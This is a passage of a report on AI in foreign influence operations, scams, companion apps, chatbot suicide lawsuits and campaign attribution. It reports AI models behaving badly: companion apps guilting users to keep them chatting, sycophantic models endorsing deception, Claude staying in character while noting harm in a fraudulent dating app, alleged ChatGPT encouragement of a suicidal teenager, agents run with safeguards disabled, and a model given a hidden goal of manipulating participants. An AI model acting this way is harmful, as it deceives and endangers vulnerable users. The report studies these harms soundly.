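The best-known count comes from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. The EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation and interference in 2025. Of these, 147 (27%) involved AI, up from 41 in 2024. Much of the AI material was low quality.

In the foreword, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, describes AI as "fully embedded" in Russian and Chinese operations. The count can neither prove this nor rule it out, because the EEAS does not monitor every region or language and warns that its sample is not representative. Some of the increase may also have come from analysts getting better at recognising AI material or looking harder for it.

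The true share could also be much higher than 27%. Analysts can often spot a synthetic video, but they are much less likely to spot an AI-edited article, and they can't see plans or internal reports. If Dark Clark's operators had used ChatGPT only for their reports, nobody outside the operation would have known that AI was involved.

### Will swarms of AI agents change this?

In most of these cases, people still ran the operation from day to day. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) expect that to change. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that persist over time, adapt and carry out an influence operation together. AI agents are models that can operate software and complete tasks by themselves. The definition excludes a person who writes posts with a chatbot and a firm that controls a thousand fake accounts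 from one dashboard.

A swarm of AI agents could join an online community and spend weeks chatting about ordinary things. Its accounts could learn which arguments members respond well to, then begin to express the same opinion in different words, dropping arguments that fail. Members might conclude that others had changed their minds, and people use others' opinions as a guide to what is true and, as in Rwanda, to what they can safely do. The agents could also argue with members one at a time, which is how AI has been most persuasive in experiments.

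Schroeder and colleagues are especially concerned about African countries with armed conflicts or weak media and regulators, such as Mali and Ethiopia. AI developers have less training data in many African languages, which could make swarms there less convincing but also harder for defenders to detect.

They found no clear evidence, as of October 2026, that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. A New York Times investigation, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes a step in that direction. According to US officials and security researchers, groups in Iran, China and Israel built hundreds of agents from open Chinese models. These agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages with very little human help. In most cases the operators had switched off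 the models' safeguards. The campaigns were crude, but Anthropic and OpenAI cannot see campaigns of this kind in their own records.

Sceptics can reply that operations have mostly failed for lack of readers, and that agents do not solve this by writing more posts. An operation whose thousand agents talked mainly to one another would still be in Category 1 or 2. OpenAI's investigators were most struck by how closely Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines resembled complex operations from before AI. Renée DiResta, who has studied online propaganda for years, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

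The sceptics' argument applies well to fake news sites and new accounts that nobody follows. It applies less well to agents that join an existing community, because they would reach its audience, much as the Iranian operators reached the readers of real news sites. The Zurich researchers did this on Reddit for months, but hundreds of agents might be harder to hide for that long, since every extra account gives investigators another chance to notice a pattern.

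## Harm to individual users through fraud, dependence and encouragement

Influence operations mostly fail because few people see them. Harm to an individual depends less on reach, since one long conversation can lead someone to lose their savings or their life. A criminal may use AI to win a victim's trust, or a company may design an app to keep people talking. A chatbot may also agree with a user whose belief or plan is dangerous, without anyone intending harm.

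### Winning a victim's trust

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run these scams. Most were low-level workers, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% found targets and chatted with them. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money.

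From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than a model.

To test whether AI could do the workers' job, the researchers asked volunteers to text two strangers on WhatsApp for a week. One was a person and the other was an AI agent that made small typos and waited before replying. The volunteers thought both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% installed it for the AI and 18% for the human. They also reported trusting the AI more.

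That is about ten people against four, and some of the gap may be because the partners recommended different apps (a productivity tool and a puzzle game). The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The trial is decent evidence that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it does so better than a professional scammer.

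Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) compared AI with human experts at a shorter kind of fraud. They sent 101 people emails containing a link, as a criminal would to steal a password. Of the people sent generic emails, 12% clicked the link. Of those sent personalised emails, 54% clicked, whether an AI or a human expert had written them. In that test, AI matched the experts at a much lower cost.

Anthropic described a much larger case in September 2026. A Chinese studio had built more than 20 dating apps, using Claude to write the software and to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged American users for messages once they had used up an allowance. About a quarter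 of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the whole app seemed genuine.

Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, so no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Gressel and colleagues found a similar weakness in three widely used moderation filters, which flagged none of their romance-baiting conversations. Most of what a romance scammer writes is friendly, so a filter that looks for threats or hate finds nothing to flag.

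Anthropic's figures come from company records, not an experiment. They show the scale of the deception, but not how much money people lost or whether they would have lost less to human scammers.

### Apps that make it hard to leave

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer users an AI friend or partner. Many sell advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played a user who chatted briefly and then announced that it was leaving.

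In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this, so companies can build such an app without these replies. The test can't show whether the other companies intended them, because a model could also have learned clingy behaviour from romantic fiction in its training data.

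The researchers then tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. They randomly assigned the companion's answer.

| Companion's answer to the goodbye | Further time in chat (seconds) | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says it wants to tell the user one more thing | 98 | 3.6 |
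| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 |

The promise of one more thing made people curious, and the other answers made some of them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment was not why they stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as they would with a human.

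Because the experiment assigned people at random, it is strong evidence that the tactics delay them. But the delay was about a minute, in a single paid conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show that the tactics make anyone dependent. The tactics may even backfire, since in a later experiment they made people more inclined to stop using the app.

The best evidence on dependence is a four-week trial with 981 people by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025). People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topics, but participants chose how long to talk, so the result may only show that lonely people talked more. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI companions reduced loneliness.

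### Chatbots that agree too much

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Training can therefore produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and tell them they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had unintentionally made the model sycophantic. The company later explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

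In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve the conflict than those who used a less agreeable model. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a reason not to reduce sycophancy.

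No ethics board would let researchers assign psychotic patients to a chatbot that feeds their delusions, so researchers have to simulate such patients instead. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) ran eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusion gradually deepens. In about 40% of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested getting help or otherwise tried to make the user safer. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how these responses would affect someone with psychosis.

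OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in a typical week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures don't show how many of those people ChatGPT harmed, and some may have found it helpful. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in any given year, so a product this popular would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on them.

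### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google and OpenAI moved in opposite directions on persuasion in 2025. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The company said the addition put its earlier research on AI manipulation into practice.

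The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the threshold as exploratory. A model reaches it when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google would have to make a detailed case that its safeguards were good enough before releasing such a model to the public.

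This threshold covers only misuse, where someone uses the model to do harm. It would apply to a model that romance scammers could use to devastating effect, but not to one that deepens users' delusions by agreeing with them.

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are part of Google's tests for this ability. People in Britain, the United States and India gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, while the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and guilt, in half of these conversations and not to deceive in the other half. Afterwards participants could act on their view, for example by investing a small bonus or giving up some of it for a trial of the supplement. At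 the end, the researchers told them that the funds, supplements and charities were invented.

An AI judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the model's replies on public policy when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed more people's views on policy than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. Both also got more people to invest their bonus. Telling the model to manipulate increased its influence on one measure in finance and one in health. On health, the model with only the hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference, and neither version significantly changed what people did.

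So the experiments mostly detected ordinary persuasion, which fits the evidence that facts persuade people more than rhetorical tricks do. The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that seems harmless in a test on Americans might harm people elsewhere.

Google had to extrapolate a long way to conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold, because someone who risks a dollar after a short chat may behave quite differently from someone who risks a pension after three months of messages. Researchers can't ethically test the pension case, so some of the extrapolation will always be guesswork.

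### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which it had used to rate how persuasive its models were. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It does not say which of these conditions persuasion fails. Persuasion may well fail the last, since people usually change their minds gradually and can change them back. Google also notes that harm from manipulation is relatively slow, but uses this only to argue against very expensive security for models that could cause it.

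OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion by relying on its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and continuing to investigate influence operations. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the risks it was still researching.

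The objection has some force. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has to test for a tracked ability and have safeguards ready before it releases a model that reaches the "high" level. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) only describes intended behaviour, and it acknowledges that the company's products "do not yet fully reflect" the spec. But most of the harm described in this section comes from how chatbots behave in ordinary use, and a test of maximum persuasive ability would probably have missed it.

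OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework includes harmful manipulation among the main risks OpenAI assesses. But according to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families have taken AI companies to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.ai, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had talked for months with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and in its last messages the chatbot asked him to "come home" to it. The company argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the case proceed,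 including the claim that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with the company and Google, which she had also sued, so no jury decided what had caused her son's death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, about six times as often as Adam did, and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued.

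In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told people close to him about his distress and got no response. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had designed it to work.

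Both companies have since changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

More suits against OpenAI followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In July, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, as reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by parents who say ChatGPT drew up the schedule their daughter used to come off her anti-seizure medicine. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more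 suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, and the suits are too recent to have gone to trial.

### How courts decide what caused a death

To win, a family has to show that the company's conduct caused the harm. Courts usually start with the "but for" test, asking whether the harm would have happened without that conduct. In a case about a defective product, they can compare what happened with what would have happened if the chatbot had behaved differently, not only if there had been no chatbot. The Raines could argue that Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had ended the conversations or alerted someone. OpenAI could answer that he would have ignored a warning or gone elsewhere.

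In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, juries decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm, and it must be more than a remote or trivial cause. It does not have to be the only cause, so a teenager's depression and a chatbot's encouragement could both qualify. But conduct normally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the family still has to answer the "but for" question.

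The user's own act may also break the chain of causation. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a free and independent act, for which a merely careless defendant isn't liable. They make exceptions, for instance when the defendant had a duty to protect the person, as a psychiatric hospital does, or caused a mental state in which the person could not control the impulse. Some courts also hold that an act does not break the chain if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct risky.

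Families can use the flagged messages, because a company whose software repeatedly detects a risk of suicide will struggle to claim that it could not foresee one. Courts are also slower to treat a child's act as a free choice. The epilepsy case is different because someone who follows a schedule for coming off a medicine normally expects to survive. If the schedule was dangerous and the patient relied on it, her decision to follow it is a poor reason to say that the chain of causation was broken.

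### What a chat log can prove

A family suing over a chatbot can establish what the user was exposed to more easily than someone investigating a propaganda campaign can for its audience. Researchers studying radio in Rwanda had to use the locations of hills and transmitters to estimate who could have heard a broadcast. Unless someone has deleted part of it, a chat log records every word the user read, when they read it and what they wrote back. It can also show what the user believed at the start.

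Lawyers can quote the same chat log accurately and still disagree about what it means. The Raines quote the messages in which ChatGPT helped their son plan his suicide, and OpenAI points to the ones in which it urged him to get help. The log also does not record most of the user's life, including what happened at school or at home that day.

It also doesn't record what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose 10 people in a large group of distressed users would die by suicide without the chatbot, and 12 die with it. The chatbot has caused two deaths, but nobody can tell from these numbers which two. For each of the 12 families, the chance that the chatbot caused their relative's death is 2/12, or about 17%. A civil court normally requires more than 50%, so on this evidence alone every family would lose. If the chatbot raised the number of deaths from 10 to 25, the chance would be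 15/25, or 60%, and every family could win, including the ten whose relative would have died anyway.

Even a comparison between groups could hide harm. If a chatbot talks five people out of suicide and pushes five others into it, the total number of suicides doesn't change, but five people have still died because of the chatbot.

The log can help in an individual case by showing a moment when the person might have turned back. According to the Raines, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where his family would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. If so, that exchange is much better evidence than any count of how often the word "suicide" appeared, because it identifies a specific chance of rescue that the chatbot helped to remove. A jury would still have to judge whether he would have left the sign, whether his family would have seen it in time, and whether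 they could have kept him safe afterwards.

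## How investigators identify who is behind a campaign

Unlike a family suing over a chatbot, the victims of an influence operation often don't know who is responsible, because the operator has hidden behind invented journalists, rented servers or a contractor. Investigators can often show that a set of accounts or websites belongs together, and sometimes name the country or company that runs it. Finding out who ordered or paid for the campaign is much harder.

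### The evidence and where it comes from

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) sorts the evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of the traces an operation leaves in computer systems, such as a website's registration. Behavioural evidence is what the operation's accounts do, and contextual evidence is what they say, when they say it and whose interests it fits. A legal and ethical assessment also helps investigators decide whether to publish a name, though it does not help them identify anyone.

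Each kind of evidence can come from open sources, which anyone can consult, from proprietary sources, which companies hold, or from classified sources, which governments hold. The matrix here gives an example of each of the twelve combinations of evidence and source.

| Source | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual | Legal and ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | A public register names a website's owner | Accounts repost the same text minutes apart | Articles repeat a government's slogans | A researcher who names the operator risks a libel suit |
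| Proprietary | A platform's login records show where a user connected from | Accounts coordinate in a private group | A campaign resembles one the platform removed earlier | Publishing the data could expose innocent users |
| Classified | An agency intercepts traffic from the operator's server | An informant describes how staff get their orders | A secret assessment sets out a government's aims | Naming the operator could expose the informant |

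Smith and colleagues describe a good use of technical evidence. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for websites RT had set up to get around the ban. They included a site only if it matched at least two technical indicators, such as a shared server address and a shared Google Analytics code. Two sites with the same Analytics code send their visitor data to the same account, so the same people probably control both.

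Behavioural evidence can be just as useful. At least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets published a false story that Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers had attacked each other. The story supposedly came from the propagandist Andrey Marochko's Telegram channel, but the Russian news agency TASS had published it before he did, so TASS must have got it from somewhere else.

Payment records would settle many cases, but outsiders can rarely get them.

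*A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment, 2025) updates the framework with new examples and keeps the same three kinds of evidence. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) leaves out classified sources and the legal and ethical column. Microsoft used the framework that year to attribute an operation against the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* to an Iranian state group.

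### When clues add up

Smith and colleagues conclude that a sound attribution needs independent clues from at least two of the three categories. To see why independence matters, suppose investigators start with a 20% suspicion that a certain firm runs a group of websites, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then find that the sites share an analytics code with the firm's own site. If that is nine times as likely when the firm runs the sites as when it doesn't, the odds rise ninefold:

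1/4 × 9 = 9/4, a probability of 9/13, or 69%

Next they find that the sites publish only during the firm's office hours, which is three times as likely if the firm runs them:

9/4 × 3 = 27/4, a probability of 27/31, or 87%

Suppose the second clue had been a shared server instead. If sites that share a code nearly always share a server too, the investigators would learn almost nothing new from it, and the probability would stay near 69%.

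Clues that are common among innocent websites also add little, however many there are. Smith and colleagues examined fondfbr.ru, the source of a false story that Ukraine had deported children to Spain. The site used a Russian registrar, hid its owner's name, shared a server with about 1,700 other sites and had free security certificates from Let's Encrypt. Smith and colleagues accept that each of these clues can be innocent but argue that together they raise confidence. The clues can't raise it much, because hundreds of millions of sites use Let's Encrypt and a Russian organisation would naturally choose a Russian registrar. The main evidence is that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded the organisation that owns the site.

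In *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*, Palmertz calls drawing strong conclusions from weak signals "overattribution" and warns that analysts who expect foreign interference are especially prone to it.

### How precise and how sure

An attribution can be correct but imprecise. It may name only the country where the operators worked. Even ties to an organisation, such as an army, don't show that the operators were carrying out its government's policy. Smith and colleagues treat proof, such as a contract, that the organisation was acting for a state as a separate and more precise level of attribution. They rank naming individuals above that.

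Public statements often don't distinguish between these levels. Pamment and Smith complain about undefined phrases such as "Kremlin-backed", and give the example of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake accounts. The company probably acted on the Russian government's behalf or instructions, but the government did not own it. This let Vladimir Putin distance himself from the company's actions.

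Investigators also say how confident they are, but some scales measure probability and others measure the quality of the evidence. The British government attaches percentages to words, so that "unlikely" means 25–35% and "highly likely" means 80–90%. On Microsoft's scale, which measures quality, high confidence generally means good information or a question that allows a solid judgement, moderate confidence means plausible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence means information that is questionable or too fragmentary. Better evidence doesn't always make one answer more probable. Excellent evidence might show that two firms are equally likely to have run a campaign, while in another case the only clue might be an anonymous tip that points clearly to one firm.

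Confidence can also vary within a single operation. Investigators may be certain that an embassy's official account speaks for its government but have little idea who runs the anonymous accounts that repeat its posts. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend stating confidence as a range, with the reasons for it and the gaps in the evidence.

### How far a state is involved

A government may run an operation, know nothing about it, or be involved to some degree in between. The security scholar Jason Healey devised a ten-step scale of government involvement in cyberattacks, and Smith and colleagues apply it to influence operations.

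| Step | What the government does |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the operation |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Wants to stop it but lacks the laws or skills |
| State-ignored | Knows about it and does nothing |
| State-encouraged | Encourages others who run it |
| State-shaped | Gives some support to others who run it, such as informal coordination |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates those who run it, often secretly, and may give technical help |
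| State-ordered | Directs others to run it on its behalf |
| State-rogue-conducted | Has officials who run it without approval |
| State-executed | Runs it with its own staff |
| State-integrated | Runs it with its own staff and outside groups together |

The scale helps governments decide how to respond. Smith and colleagues suggest that a state-shaped operation may merit a diplomatic protest, while a state-integrated one could justify sanctions.

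The first two steps are poorly suited to influence operations. Most countries have laws against hacking, so it makes sense to ask whether a government enforces them. But much of what an influence operation publishes is legal speech, and a government that promised to stop all of it would have to censor its own citizens.

It is difficult to tell from outside whether a government encouraged an operation or coordinated it. Officials repeating the operation's claims is a sign of encouragement that anyone can see. Evidence of coordination would include contracts, shared information or technical help, which a government that wants to hide its role will hide first.

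### A campaign about Ukrainian corruption

Smith and colleagues tested the whole method on a campaign that portrayed Ukraine's government as hopelessly corrupt. Between July and December 2023, Ukrainian analysts collected more than 130,000 messages about corruption. They identified 86 incidents in this collection, each a cluster of at least six messages on the same theme, such as the claim that Ukraine resells Western weapons.

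The technical evidence included the timing of posts. In a sample of 50 incidents, Telegram channels reposted the same material within one to three minutes. Many posts came from one channel, Politika Strany, and channels posing as local Ukrainian media passed them on. The analysts' software also identified 462 sources as affiliated with Russia and 223 as bots.

The behavioural evidence included comments under posts by Ukrainian news outlets. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 almost identical comments accusing President Zelenskyy and the United States of profiting from military aid. The wording matched templates that a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia had given its followers. The contextual evidence was that the messages echoed Russian state media and surged after Zelenskyy visited the United States in December.

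Smith and colleagues judged the campaign "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia, with high confidence (80% or more). They had no proof of direct command, so they did not call it "state-ordered". They ruled out rogue officials because state media openly promoted the same claims. They also noted that they had no record of payments or contracts, and that some people spreading the messages may not have known whom they were helping.

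Russia was very plausibly involved, but the upper end of the investigators' judgement goes further than their evidence. They say coordination usually shows up in contracts, shared information or technical support, and they had no evidence of any of these. A channel that hands out templates shows that somebody organised the comments, but not that a government did.

Part of the contextual evidence is also circular. The analysts classed incidents as pro-Kremlin partly because their messages matched Kremlin propaganda, so that match can't also count as independent evidence. The copied comments and the timing of the posts don't have this problem.

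Even the word "high" can mean different things. Smith and colleagues print a comparison of scales in which 80% is "high" on one and "very high" on two others.

### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a website that called itself an expert community and listed an address in Israel. The site published reports attacking Western governments and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI concluded that the account holders were "very likely" in Russia.

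The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs that they were Russian. They also used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. The language alone is weak evidence, especially here, since more than a million Israelis speak Russian. The instruction to hide it is stronger evidence, because a genuine institute in Israel would have less reason to give it.

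One article on the website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans called their government of Social Democrats, liberals and Greens the "traffic-light coalition", after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. An English or German writer would be unlikely to use the word, so someone had probably written the article in a Slavic language and put it through translation software. The word is evidence of the writer's language, but not of where the writer lived.

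OpenAI also checked 36 articles published under experts' names on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One was a Migration Policy Institute article whose authors included Kate Hooper. The Burke Institute had published it under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. The copying is strong evidence that the institute was deceiving its readers, but it doesn't indicate which country the operators were in.

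The operators' other activity may be the most revealing clue. One wrote German posts for a Telegram channel that attacked Ukraine and called for better relations with Russia. Another made logos for a dozen channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. Someone who preferred to read Russian was apparently keeping track of channels aimed at several other countries.

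A handful of real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles. OpenAI said it could not determine how these people, the institute and the operators in Russia were connected. They may have been knowing partners, or they may have believed the institute was genuine, like the local researchers who worked for the fake Social Research Center in Latin America.

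The institute denies the charge. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it "strongly rejects" a report in *Le Monde* based on OpenAI's findings. Jessica Brandt, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, points out that the statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial that it was the institute's partner. At least three of the council's current and former experts appeared on the institute's website, and none of them had heard of the institute.

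The attribution therefore identifies only the country, which is the least precise level. OpenAI did not name an organisation in Russia or show that the Russian government was involved.

### LKM and its unknown client

In the LKM case, investigators named a company, a French advertising agency, but could not say who it worked for. Anthropic found that the agency had used Claude to write and rewrite articles for its fake news sites, each of which looked like an independent local newsroom.

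| Clue | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The sites ran on shared hosting, behind a single deployment | One operator controlled them | For whom the operator worked |
| Someone in France registered their domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 | They were one project | Who planned it |
| Most of the 250 or more accounts that commented on their posts dated from June and July 2025 | The accounts were part of the project | Whether the operator made them or bought them |
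| On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes | One system published them | Who wanted them published |
| Most of the 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo supported its government | A client may have had a stake in the conflict with Rwanda | Which client, if any |

The first four clues support one another well. Genuine newspapers often publish the same agency story at the same time, and many unrelated sites share a host, but 70 independent newsrooms that opened in the same ten weeks would be very unlikely to do both. Anthropic could also tie the shared deployment to a single Claude account. It does not explain how it linked that account to LKM, so outsiders have to take that step on trust.

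The evidence about the client is much weaker. The sites took different political sides for different audiences, which is more typical of an agency with several clients than of a party or government with its own cause. Anthropic thinks one or more of these clients may have had an interest in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. But the 318 articles were under 4% of the network's 8,913, and an agency might have run them to attract readers or to show other clients what it could do. Anthropic could not confirm any client and found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

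### Who benefits, and false flags

Asking who benefits from a campaign can suggest where to look for its operator, but several groups usually benefit from the same message. The fake news from rural Bangladesh helped the Awami League and also fitted some of India's interests. Anthropic could not link it to the party or to any state, and the person who made it could simply have been a supporter.

An operator can also plant clues that point to someone else, which investigators call a false flag. Microsoft warns that states have designed campaigns to look like the work of other states, and that different countries often have the same goals. False flags work best against contextual evidence, since anyone can copy a government's slogans. A platform's login records or a payment from a particular bank account are harder to fake.

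People who spread an operation's material may have no connection with it. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that tracks disinformation, reminds analysts that "endorsement is not attribution". Pamment and Smith describe a Facebook group that an influence operation set up to organise a demonstration, and that Facebook removed in 2018. Hundreds of real people had signed up because they cared about the issue, and it would be absurd to call them foreign agents.

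### What AI changes

Language mistakes are one of investigators' best clues, and AI is removing them. In the Burke case, the mistakes that OpenAI found were not in the comments ChatGPT had written. One, "svetofor", came from an article that OpenAI's models had not generated. Another came from a Telegram channel posing as American, which promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". A more careful operator would have had a language model check this text too.

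Operators may also get better at using language to disguise who they are. An operator who wants to frame Russia can now ask a model for English with convincing Russian mistakes, which once required someone who knew both languages well. There is no evidence that this happened in the Burke case.

Investigators could once assume that an elaborate operation needed a large organisation, probably with a state behind it. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a cyberattack, because AI lets individuals do work that used to take a skilled team. The same is probably becoming true of influence operations. An investigator who saw only the output from Bangladesh might well have thought that many people produced it.

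AI companies can read an operator's prompts, which social media platforms never see, and some operators reveal who they are in them. Three Iranian operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, but repeatedly mentioned their locations, institutions and jobs in conversation. Some of their documents had the institution's name in the footer. Anthropic could therefore link each operation to a particular state propaganda body, which is far more precise than most attributions based on public posts.

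This advantage may not last. AI companies now publish such findings, so careful operators have good reason to stop naming their employers or to switch to open models.

AI companies also lose sight of an operation once the operator publishes the material elsewhere, where social media platforms can begin to see it. Both learn more when they share information. After OpenAI shared its information about the Burke Institute, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. According to Brandt, Meta also reported that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic websites.

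### Who is able to attribute

Most public attributions depend on data that the public can't check. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations by 24 organisations. Only 19 made an attribution of their own, while 26 repeated someone else's, ten added evidence to someone else's, and four made none. Two reports that blame the same country may therefore rest on a single finding. The original finding often came from Facebook or Twitter, which gave selected researchers advance notice of a takedown but not the technical data behind it. In one case, the research company Graphika said it could not verify a platform's claim that Russian military intelligence was responsible.

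Companies also have their own interests. A platform that names a government may lose advertising revenue or access to that country's market, or face new regulation.

Independent researchers have lost much of their access to platform data. Smith and colleagues say restrictions in 2024 and 2025 have made open-source investigation harder. Access affects what researchers find as well as how much. In the EEAS sample for 2025, 88% of the recorded posts and other content came from X, partly because its data was easier to get.

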